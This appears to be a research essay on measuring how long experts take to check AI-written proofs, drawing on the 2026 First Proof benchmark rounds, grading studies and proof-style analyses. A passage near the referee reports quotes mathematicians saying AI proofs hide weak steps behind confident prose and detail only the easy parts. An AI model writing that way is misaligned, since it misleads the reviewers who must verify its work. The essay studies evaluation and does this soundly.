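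Nobody has measured how much time a reference solution saves a human reader, and the evidence from AI graders is mixed. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had o3 score proofs from 0 to 7, and its average error fell from 1.68 points to 1.33 when it had a reference solution. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, eight AI judges only had to say whether a proof was correct, and a reference solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. Knowing how a full solution goes may matter more for assigning partial credit than for judging correctness. If this also holds for people, which is a guess, a referee who only needs to find one fatal error might gain less from a reference solution than these grading projects suggest.

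The terms of employment can also affect how long grading takes. Pandit and colleagues hired annotators through a company, and Ma and colleagues paid theirs and had them work together in meeting rooms. Annotators paid by the proof have more reason to hurry than those paid by the hour, so a new study that paid differently could find a different average time even with the same people and the same proofs.

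### Comparisons that nobody timed

The collection of graded proofs best suited to the proposal has no published grading times. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 840 proofs, one from each of 14 models on each of 60 olympiad-style problems, using the same grading guidelines for every model. The models' scores ranged from 12% to 89% on the easier half of the problems. If the graders had recorded when they started and finished each proof, the team could have compared reading times across models without matching the problems for difficulty.

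While preparing for the 2025 IMO, the same team at Google DeepMind compared human and automatic grades for 170 internal systems on the 30 harder problems. If the company kept its graders' timesheets, it may already have something close to the missing series. However, someone who has read a hundred attempts at a problem knows where attempts usually fail, so the graders' experience would reduce the time they spent on the later, stronger systems. Bringing in a few new graders at each stage would show how large that effect was.

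Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that a stronger model's proofs are harder to judge. Their main collection has 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which experts scored from 0 to 7. Two experts scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of those cases. The experts also scored proofs by two much smaller models on 36 of the problems, and about 70% of these proofs got zero. Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker models' proofs are generally easier to grade, but their evidence comes from their automatic grader, whose average error was 0.43 points on the small models' proofs and 0.93 on the main collection. People would probably find hopeless proofs easier to grade too. If so, checking time would rise somewhat as models improved and hopeless proofs disappeared, even if experts were not close to their limit.

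Automatic grading has begun to replace the human checking of newer models' proofs that a time series of experts' hours would need. Kong and colleagues had experts with PhD-level training check 888 proofs from beginning to end and separate fatal errors from repairable ones. But they used a program to score GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 245 problems. The program checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On 94 test proofs with expert verdicts, the program accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones.

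None of the six collections records how many hours people spent grading proofs from those four models. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out too late for Gonzalez and colleagues to include. The cost of expert time is also leading researchers to avoid grading model-written proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite that cost as one reason they built the test set in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* from 48 human-made solutions with planted errors. Such a set is useful for testing graders, but it can't show how long the latest model's proofs take to read.

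A new study would not have to be large. Pandit and colleagues spent about 510 hours on 200 proofs, including all the reviews, and reading each proof once would take 300 hours in total. A team could give the same 80 problems to a current model and time new annotators on a random mix of old and new solutions, so that the same people read both. The team would have to check that the new model had not memorised the published solutions.

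Even then, the finding would apply only to short proofs of known results. Every annotator in the timed studies had a reference solution and could assume that the problem was solvable. A journal referee often has neither advantage, since the claim may be false and the referee may be the first person to read the argument closely. Refereeing is also usually unpaid and competes with the referee's own research. Timing paid annotators who have a list of duties can show how long a thorough check takes, but a volunteer may stop well before that. First Proof's referees, who judged attempts at unpublished research problems, were in a position closer to that of a journal referee.

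## Refereeing under a fixed time limit in the First Proof benchmark

First Proof comes closer than any other project to repeating the same measurement on research-level proofs. In February, June and October 2026, its organisers had AI systems attempt unpublished research problems and then published what experts thought of the answers. But the results can't show whether checking now takes longer, mainly because the referees in June and October had to do it within a two-day meeting.

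### The rounds of 2026

According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, eleven mathematicians set the first ten problems on 5 February, and the results came out on 14 February. The human proofs were at most five pages long. Anyone could enter, and the organisers let mathematicians discuss the answers on an online message board instead of appointing referees. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts still disagreed about one of DeepMind's six when the magazine reported on the round in mid-March. Abouzaid told the magazine that the organisers had learned "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results." Moskowitz writes in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the February solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

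*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran the June round much more like a journal. They chose problems with human proofs of up to eight pages and limited the AI answers to twelve pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to draft, criticise and revise a proof. One harness produced no answer to one problem because of a technical failure, so there were 39 submissions. The organisers found three referees for each problem, 30 in all, and assigned two or three to each submission. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June.

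Each submission carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees did not know which system had written it. This would help a study of checking time, because referees can't decide to skim a proof based on the model's reputation.

Referees chose among four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Under the organisers' test, an error or gap was minor if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that nobody would need to review the fix. A "major" grade therefore meant that somebody would have to read the proof again. The editors combined the reports into one verdict per submission. They judged 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The first two grades counted as a pass. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed six problems.

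In October the limit on human proofs rose to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade five systems. The reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Anthropic's harness, Siege, withheld answers to five problems, leaving 45 submissions. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an answer passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four, Siege three, and Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, none.

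| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems | open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Submissions | no fixed number | 39 | 45 |
| Who checked | informal online discussion | 30 referees over two days | 30 referees over two days |
| Problems passed by the best system | about 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Most hours per submission, all referees together (estimate) | unknown | 12 | 11 |

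*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The same warning applies to checking time. Like other benchmark builders, the organisers also chose June's problems based on what current models could do, and none of the models they tried beforehand solved any of the ten they kept.

### Two days for everything

Neither the June report nor the October announcement gives the hours that referees worked, but we can estimate a rough upper limit from the length of the meetings. If 30 people each worked two eight-hour days, they had 480 hours in total. That is about 12 hours per submission in June and 11 in October, divided among the submission's referees. With two or three referees per submission, a single reading could have averaged at most 4 to 6 hours in June, and 3.5 to 5.5 hours in October if submissions had as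 many referees then. The real averages were probably lower, since the referees also had to write reports and take breaks.

Referees may have kept reading after they went home, in which case the ceiling is too low. The June report dates the grading from 4 to 8 June, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives 8 to 14 October. The editors needed some of those days to reach their verdicts, and neither source says whether the referees kept working. If every referee worked a third full day, the June ceiling would rise to about 18 hours per submission.

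The figure fell from 12 hours to 11 because the organisers invited the same number of people for the same number of days and received six more submissions. The difficulty of checking the proofs played no part. If Siege had answered all ten problems, the October figure would have been 9.6 hours. A plot of these numbers would show checking time falling as the models improved and the problems grew longer, but it would measure only the timetable.

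Referees could still divide their two days unevenly. In June each referee worked on one problem and could read several systems' attempts at it, so a log of reading times would have allowed a direct comparison of the systems. The organisers published the systems' running times to a tenth of an hour and the cost of almost every attempt, but they did not publish a log of the referees' reading times.

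The June referees also reached a verdict on every submission, whereas the February checkers had been unable to settle some. This doesn't mean checking had become easier. Litt told Scientific American that the February models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct proofs. The June referees had at most 468 pages to read, because the organisers capped each answer at twelve pages. They were also specialists with two days set aside, and the organisers gave each modest research funding for the work. Abouzaid nonetheless named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings, according to Moskowitz, who adds that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Abouzaid had said nearly the same thing after February, so the two remarks can't show whether checking had become harder.

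### Disagreement as a substitute for hours

When the time is fixed, better-hidden flaws lead to more missed errors instead of longer checks. The invented reader from the simple model, who gives up after 4 hours, misses 14% of flaws at first and 37% once the flaws are twice as well hidden. Nobody at a refereeing meeting can count the misses, but with two referees per proof it is possible to count the cases where only one of them objects. If each referee misses a flaw with probability *m*, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one of them finds it is

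2*m*(1 − *m*)

This gives a disagreement rate of 23% for the easier flaws and 47% for the harder ones. Disagreement between referees would have roughly doubled, and the organisers could see that without knowing which referee was right.

Under the formula, disagreement peaks when referees miss half of the flaws (*m* = 50%). If they missed 80%, they would disagree about only 32% of flawed proofs, because both would miss the flaw in most of the rest. A fall in disagreement could therefore mean that referees were coping better or that they were so overloaded that they missed most flaws.

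A later study appears to show that referees often disagreed in June. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the June submissions into FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI proof checkers. They discarded one error-ridden system and then kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of the 39 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

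But the second filter also removed proofs on which the referees agreed. Barkallah and colleagues don't give a count for each filter, but the counts can be worked out from the editors' verdicts. The discarded system was almost certainly Princeton's Momus, which passed only one problem, and dropping it removed ten submissions. Of the other 29, the editors had failed 13, which matches the 13 flawed proofs in the test. They had judged 5 essentially flawless, and 3 of those stayed. The second filter therefore removed 13 proofs: 2 of the flawless ones and all 11 that needed minor revisions. It kept a proof only if every referee called it flawless or every referee found it seriously flawed, so it removed even proofs that every referee said needed minor revisions. According to the editors' summaries, the referees agreed on minor revisions for at least six of the 11.

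The June referees agreed closely on which proofs should fail. If the count is right, no referee would have passed any of the 13 flawed proofs. By comparison, two independent referees who each missed 14% of flaws would have disagreed on about three of them.

Some of these failures were hard to miss. One answer proved a weaker theorem than the problem asked for. Another cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The referees were also not fully independent. They were told to make their own judgments but could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, and a referee who learns of a false step from a colleague will no longer disagree. Their reports compare the AI answers with the human solution, so they too had a reference solution. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the second problem, was evidently one of its referees, since a referee complained that an answer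 failed to cite "mine" and the missing paper was Schwartz's.

Still, the referees caught errors they could easily have missed. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning there can be exceptions with total probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

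The referees of ProofCouncil's answer to the eighth problem spent a lot of time on whether one claim was true. The answer presented the claim as a known fact from the literature, but one of its two citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees decided that the claim was probably true, that nobody had proved it, and that a proof would take substantial work. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the system's own AI critic had accepted the answer. When they later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade it, the model recommended minor revisions and changed its recommendation only after seeing the human solution. A referee in a hurry could make the same mistake, because the claim was plausible and came with references.

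None of this shows how many errors got past all the referees. Any such errors would be in the 17 submissions that passed. The organisers published those proofs with the referees' reports, so other mathematicians can look for flaws in them without a time limit.

Requests for an extra referee would be another sign of strain, but there were none under the June rules because the editors decided beforehand which submissions should have three referees. They based this on how intricate the submissions looked and partly on quick opinions from the problems' authors. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, a third expert stepped in when the first two disagreed. If First Proof switched to that system, the number of third readings would be worth tracking.

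A referee who gives no recommendation may also have run out of time. The summary for ProofCouncil's answer to the tenth problem mentions "the two reviewers who recorded a recommendation", which suggests that a third did not, but it doesn't explain why. One of the two thought an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the proof, which is at least as long as the whole meeting.

### A price on wrong answers

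In June, wrong answers carried no penalty, so even a proof with a 5% chance of being right was worth submitting. Under October's rules, an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. First Proof introduced the penalty to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *From Solvers to Research* interprets the penalty as including the burden of reading an incorrect proof in the evaluation.

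Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system believes its proof has probability *p* of being correct. Its expected score from submitting is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is positive only if *p* is above 50%. If wrong proofs scored −0.5 on average, the threshold would fall to one in three. The penalty therefore sets how likely a proof has to be correct before it is worth a referee's time.

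Siege was the only system that withheld whole answers, and three of its five submissions passed. Humanize answered all ten problems, and every answer contained major errors. If the referees had spread their 480 hours evenly, checking those ten answers would have taken up to 107 hours. It probably took less, since a bad proof can be quick to reject. But a set of answers costs little to produce by comparison. GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36, and checking its answers could also have taken 107 hours.

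The incentive is weaker than the formula suggests, because the headline result is the number of problems passed. A wrong answer doesn't lower that number, so a team that cares mostly about the headline can still submit everything. The published rules also penalise wrong proofs regardless of how long they take to refute, so a proof with an error on the first page could receive the same score as one that occupies three specialists for a day.

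The penalty also makes checking times harder to compare, because a system that withholds its doubtful proofs changes which proofs the referees see. The average checking time will rise if the system withholds hopeless attempts that referees would have rejected in minutes, and fall if it withholds long, uncertain arguments. A study would have to record the withheld problems along with the checking hours, just as it would have to record abandoned checks.

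### Solving time as a scale of difficulty

The June round also produced difficulty ratings that the checking could not have influenced. Before testing any system, the organisers asked the contributors to estimate the difficulty of their problems, for instance by giving the time taken to solve them. Six of the ten gave a usable time.

| Problem | Time to solve, according to its contributors | Systems that passed |
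|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | two or three weeks, expected for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

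Mathematicians took anywhere from an afternoon to several months to solve the problems, and these times did not predict very well which ones AI systems could solve. Two of the three systems that answered the lattice problem solved it, although it had taken two mathematicians 4 to 5 months. All four systems failed on the geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of three or four full working days.

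Solving time depends heavily on what the solver already knows. The first problem took its contributors several days, but one of its referees said that an expert who knew certain recent papers could solve it in a few hours. For the second problem, Schwartz said that a good graduate student who knew Schwartz's earlier proof of a related conjecture might solve it fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. An AI system that has read the literature is closer to the solver who knows the relevant work, while a referee may or may not know it.

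The time it takes to find a proof can also be a poor guide to the time it takes to check one. The contributors of the first problem wrote that once they had the pattern of the argument, "the verification is elementary." The lattice problem took months to solve, but its human proof still had to fit on eight pages. The AI's proof may also not resemble the human one. ProofCouncil solved the problem about stochastic differential equations with a new approach, so the contributors spent their 4 to 5 weeks on a different argument from the one the referees read.

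Giving newer systems the same problems would avoid the need for a difficulty scale. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the June problems to their system, Ansatz, which recorded full solutions to nine of the ten, including the geometry problem, and a partial result on the other. But an AI verifier judged the results, so there are no human checking times to compare with those from June.

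The human proofs offer another way to compare rounds. First Proof already has an expert referee check each one before it tests the AI systems. Suppose a referee also read the human proof of a problem under the same conditions as the AI proofs, with a note of the time for each. In the earlier regression, the problem's difficulty and the reader's speed add the same amount to both logarithms, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

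log(AI hours) − log(human hours) = *a* × log(AI length ÷ human length) + generation effect

Here the generation effect measures how much longer an AI proof takes to check than a human proof of the same length. If AI proofs took 1.5 times as long in one round and twice as long in the next, the two ratios could be compared even though the problems and referees had changed. The referees would have to read the proofs in random order. They would also need enough time to finish, or the meeting's time limit would again determine the result.

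First Proof plans to hold its next round in the first half of January 2027 and to test open-weight systems separately from the leading ones. If the organisers included GPT-6 Astra again alongside its successor, the same referees could record how long they spend checking each model's proofs for the same unpublished problems.

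## How proof style and length distort the measure

Having the same referees check two models' proofs of the same problems would control for difficulty and differences between referees, but not for length. The proposal compares proofs of equal length because a longer proof usually contains more mathematics. But one model can use nearly twice as many words as another to prove the same theorem, and the extra words may take little time to check.

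### One set of theorems, three models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, measured how much the writing varies when the theorems stay the same. They had three models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite (Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and the earlier propositions), but not Euclid's proof. It had to write a step-by-step proof and list every item it used. The researchers compared these proofs with Heath's English translation of Euclid.

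The team measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items both cited by the number at least one cited. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between Opus and Heath. Two runs of the same model should have fairly high overlap, but the other two models' citations were also closer, on the whole, to those of Opus than to Heath's.

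The models' proofs relied on first principles more often than Heath's. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. For example, Euclid uses three earlier theorems to prove by contradiction that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. The AI proof cites none of those theorems and works directly from the definition of proportion.

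The low citation overlap with Heath makes the arguments look more different than they were. In the final sorting, 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same line of argument as Heath's and differed only in how detailed their citations were, for instance by naming an assumption that Heath leaves unstated. Another 27% used a different valid argument, and the rest had exactly the same citations as Heath's.

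The proofs also differed a lot in length. Heath's average 314 words, Opus's 568, Fable's 702 and Astra's 375. Nobody timed the checking, so suppose that every proof took 20 minutes to check.

| Text | Words per proof | Citations per proof | Minutes per 100 words | Minutes per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 314 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | about 10.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
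| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | about 10.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |

If a team had measured checking time for Fable's proofs in one half-year and for Astra's in the next, the time per 100 words would have risen by 87%, even though no reader had spent longer checking.

The regression described earlier has the same weakness. A team would probably estimate its length coefficient, *a*, from proofs of different theorems, where longer proofs do take longer to check. If *a* came out at 1, the regression would attribute the whole 87% to the change of model, and at 0.5 the false rise would still be 37%.

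Timing a human proof of each problem for comparison doesn't remove the distortion if the formula still includes the length of the AI proof. If Heath's proofs also took 20 minutes each to check, then with *a* = 1, Fable's proofs would seem to take 45% as long as human proofs of the same length and Astra's 84%, which is the same 87% rise.

### Other things to divide by

Dividing checking time by the number of steps works only if everyone agrees on what a step is. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, one answer in First Proof's June round justified a line with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1." If that counts as a step, so should hundreds of lines that human authors leave out. One person could split all the proofs into steps by the same rules, but a line of algebra and a bare assertion of the hardest claim would still count as one step each.

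Dividing checking time by the number of cited results happens to remove the false rise in the Euclid example, because Fable and Astra cited about equally often. But it makes every model's proofs look far quicker to check than Heath's. The count also depends on how fully a model cites the results it uses. In the October round, First Proof's reviewers found the citations adequate in 4 of Astra's 10 answers and in 7 of 10 from ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as a base model. If the next model cited everything it relied on, its checking time per citation would fall, even though the referee would have more papers to open.

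The length of the shortest known proof is a better denominator because it does not change when a model becomes wordier. If Heath's proofs stood in for the shortest ones, every model in the example would come out at 6.4 minutes per 100 words.

The shortest known proof can change quickly, which distorts checking time per page. The Komlós conjecture states that, given any list of vectors of length at most 1, one can add or subtract each vector so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant, however many vectors there are. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), the first proof was quite technical and used heavy machinery. Much of that machinery turned out to be unnecessary for anyone who didn't need the best constant, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof. If a referee spent 20 hours checking a first proof when the shortest known version had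 20 pages, and somebody later found a 10-page version, the same check would go from one hour per page to two.

Something similar can happen with minor results. In *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician describes replacing a complicated AI proof with a two-page argument that proves something slightly stronger. A team could keep one reference proof per problem for the whole series, even if someone later finds another proof. If every generation attempts the same problems, the team can compare total hours without a denominator.

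### Why some proofs take longer to check

Writing style still affects total checking hours in several ways. The simplest is padding, which adds easy pages. Suppose a proof has five hard pages that take an hour each to check. The next model writes the same five pages and adds five pages of routine detail, which take six minutes each. The total rises from 5 hours to 5.5, while the time per page falls from 60 minutes to 33.

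The June referees saw plenty of padding. One answer to the computability problem proved facts that no mathematician would have bothered to prove, and it was so pedantic that the referees sometimes lost track of the argument. Padding may come from how developers train models. In slides on AI-written Lean proofs, Macbeth (2025) notes that training had not rewarded the systems for short or "good" proofs, and describes much of one solution as irrelevant. If a developer starts to reward brevity, the next generation of models could write much shorter proofs without any change in the mathematics.

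Padding can also hide errors. A referee who has learned to spend six minutes on a routine page could easily miss a mistake in a tedious calculation.

An unfamiliar route makes the argument itself slower to follow, which can offset the time saved by a shorter proof. After the switch from Fable to Astra, the proofs were little more than half as long, but an AI judge found that 161 of Astra's took a different route from Heath's, compared with 34 of Fable's 465. A reader who had learned geometry from Euclid might still need more time for Astra's proofs.

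Unfamiliar routes are also hard to separate from difficulty. Opus took a different route for about 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69% of those with the longest. If research problems follow the same pattern, the hardest will also tend to have the least familiar proofs.

Readers can get used to an unfamiliar approach to a proof. Two of the June answers to the computability problem, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness, used similar arguments. One referee of the UCLA answer quoted their own earlier report on a similar AI solution, so they had probably done much of the work already. Li and colleagues hope that mathematicians will learn to expect proofs built from first principles and so find them easier to read.

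Suppose a referee needs 6 hours to check the first proof in a new style and 4 hours to check the tenth. A team that times three proofs from each new model soon after its release will mostly record the slow early readings. If the next model keeps the same style, its proofs will seem easier to check because the referees have had practice. The mathematician who wrote the two-page proof also noticed the effect of familiarity. That proof was closer in style to the mathematician's earlier work, and the mathematician could keep it in mind but not the AI's, while admitting that people find this easier with their own proofs.

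The third effect comes from detail in the wrong places. Abouzaid and colleagues say a recurring theme in the June reports was that the AI answers treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes claiming that "standard arguments" were enough. All four answers to the topology problem explained standard facts at unnecessary length and left out some of the less standard arguments. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the eighth problem was mostly lucid, but it explained easy material at length and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works unrelated to the claim.

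A missing hard step can shorten or lengthen a check. If the gap is obvious and nobody can see how to fill it, the referee can reject the proof and stop. If the claim looks plausible, the referee may have to try to prove it, as happened with ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem.

Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who helped to set the February problems, noticed at the time that a model gave a lot of detail on the easy parts and very little at the crux. In June he told Johnson (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026) that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right" and that the AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way." Litt had told Scientific American in March that students make errors without trying to, but "the models are not very honest."

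Both remarks fit the referees' complaint that the writing gives a false idea of where the argument is weak, but neither is evidence that models intend to deceive. Human authors usually write more when a step is hard, or admit that they can't prove it. Without these signals, a referee has to treat every confident sentence as a possible gap, which takes time even if the proof turns out to be correct.

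### What readers expect

Research on how mathematicians read proofs suggests why misplaced detail could cause so much trouble. Weber observed and interviewed mathematicians and found that they checked a proof differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written it. A referee has no settled expectations of an AI-written proof to guide the checking in this way.

Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out why one line followed from the other. If this is how experts check proofs, they should get through a page of spelled-out algebra quickly, because the reasons are already there, but they could spend hours on a single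 sentence that asserts the hard step without justifying it.

It is less clear whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock doubted it, because the first pass through a proof took about half of the total reading time on average. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that mathematicians often did skim first. Those proofs were short. The case that mathematicians skim is stronger for long papers, where referees go straight to the key places, according to Greiffenhagen's editors.

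A referee who skims needs the layout to show where the key parts are, as it often does in human proofs. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), an online thread about AI-written proofs, Tao pointed out that the search for a proof affects how people present it, including its order and notation. AI-written proofs can lack these clues or contain false ones. ProofCouncil's answer to the computability problem had correct technical details, but one referee called its summary of the strategy "at best misleading," so a referee who relied on the summary would have started with the wrong plan.

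Emily Riehl, a mathematician in the same thread, noted that readers can often supply a missing argument in a human proof, and that the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Referees used to such proofs have good reason to let small gaps pass. If they treat AI-written proofs the same way, they will finish sooner but miss more errors than if they stop trusting the author, which will take longer but may let fewer errors through.

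### Noise or part of the load

One could argue that the effects of style are noise and that a study should remove them as thoroughly as it can. Checking time is meant to show whether the mathematics is getting too hard for experts to check, and a wordy or badly organised proof of an easy theorem is no evidence of that. A developer could also change a model's style in the next release, which would make checking times jump for reasons unrelated to the experts' limits.

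But a referee has to check the proof as it is written. Bad writing can raise *τ*, the average time a reader would need to find a flaw, just as deep mathematics can, and a referee who gives up after 4 hours will miss more flaws in either case. Padding also lengthens the queue by taking up hours that referees could spend on other papers. If the aim is to predict missed errors, the total hours should include the effects of style. Removing those effects helps in deciding how to respond to a rise in hours, because an editor can fix bad writing but not an argument that is too deep for the available experts.

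A proof can be hard to read even when its mathematics is correct. In the June round, all three referees found the UCLA harness's proof about lattices complete and correct, but one wrote that "it is quite difficult to check line-by-line." Another called the writing a stream of consciousness, but "pretty routine to check." Both read the same text, so the effect of style depends on the reader. The regression can't represent this because it has one overall speed for each reader and one overall effect for each generation. To account for this, a team would need to let the generation effect vary by reader.

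In the October round, First Proof found the exposition "generally weak." About a third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for exposition. Only one of its ten answers failed on correctness, so at least two of the badly written ones must have been correct.

If First Proof keeps these exposition scores, they could show whether a rise in checking time coincides with worse writing. But they can't replace a measure of readability that is independent of the check. A referee who has just struggled with a proof for five hours will probably score its exposition low, whether the trouble came from the writing or the mathematics.

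A clearly written proof can also be hard to check. One June referee ranked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the topology problem among the two best written. The answer computed the homology of a space, which roughly means counting its holes of each dimension. There are several standard ways to do this, and the only indication of which one the answer used was the word "cellular" near the end. The editors noted that this made the answer difficult to verify.

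### One argument in two styles

The most direct way to separate style from mathematics is to time readers on two versions of the same argument. *ProofDiff* (2026), a system that compares proofs argument by argument, includes suitable pairs of proofs. In one pair, Claude wrote a detailed proof of the mean value theorem, and GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to make it concise but keep it complete. Timing readers on these two texts would measure the effect of padding. Another pair contains two proofs that the real numbers are uncountable, one using the classic diagonal argument and the other using measure theory. Timing readers on those would measure the effect of an unfamiliar approach. Experts could check proofs of these textbook theorems in minutes, so a real study would need research problems.

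Suppose a team takes proofs of the same problems from two generations and has one editor rewrite them all in a common style. It then times experts on the original and rewritten versions. The numbers here are invented:

| | Original version | Common style |
|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Newer generation | 6 hours | 3.3 hours |

Checking time rises by 50% for the original proofs but by only 10% for the versions rewritten in a common style, so most of the increase comes from the writing. If checking time for the rewritten proofs had also risen by 50%, from 3 hours to 4.5, style would have explained none of the increase.

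The editor could shorten routine passages, reorder the argument and standardise the notation, but would have to leave any gap in a hard step, because filling it would add mathematics that the model had not supplied. To find out how much time referees spend filling such gaps, the team could prepare a third version with the missing steps added.

No expert should read two versions of the same proof, because the second reading would be quicker. With 20 problems from one field, there would be 80 texts, including originals and rewrites. Eight experts could each read one text per problem, so that every text had two readers. At the invented reading times, this would take about 650 hours, or two full weeks for each expert. The experts would also need to practice on both models' proofs beforehand, or the newer style could look harder just because it was new.

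A method that takes less work is to record how long referees spend on each part of a proof. Before they begin, the person who contributed the problem could mark the hardest step in each proof, and the referees could log their time on that step separately. Extra time on the routine pages would suggest padding. Extra time on the hardest step could mean either that the mathematics was deeper or that the model had left out the explanation, and the third version would help distinguish the two. If the extra time shrank as the referees read more proofs by the same model, unfamiliarity would be the more likely cause.

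Authors could also routinely ask a second model to shorten a proof before submitting it, so that the referee would need to check only the shorter version. But a simple request may not change how a model argues. When Li and colleagues told Astra to prefer established theorems to first principles, its citations hardly changed. A rewrite could also introduce an error or make a weak step sound more convincing. Riehl suggests that authors instead provide formal proofs of the most delicate arguments, so that they can use the prose to explain the main ideas. Referees would then save time on the steps where they now have to fill in the most detail. Anyone tracking checking times would have to record when authors adopted this practice, since the hours could fall sharply even if the models' writing stayed the same.

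## How long well-known AI proofs took to check

Famous proofs have fuller public records than ordinary ones, so they are a natural place to look for checking times. These records usually include names, dates and page counts, but rarely the hours anyone spent checking.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Some proofs took years to check even before AI could write them. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that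 the referees had run out of energy.

In a study of checking time, the panel's review would count as an abandoned check. Nobody published the panel's hours, and they are hard to infer from the dates. The total would be about 3,800 hours if each referee spent two weeks a year on the proof, and about 19,000 if each spent ten. Hales then led a team that finished a formal proof in August 2014, eleven years after the panel reported.

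### A short proof with nine readers

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a simplified version of the proof and comments from each of the nine authors.

Erdős had believed that the number of pairs at distance one could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, *n*. The best known arrangement was a square grid. The model replaced the whole numbers behind the grid with larger and larger number systems, and got at least *n*^(1+*ε*) pairs for a fixed *ε* above zero. In the companion paper's explicit example, *ε* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, the bound gives twice as many pairs as points only when *n* has more than 10³⁶ digits, so a checker has to follow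 the argument and can't confirm the result by plotting points.

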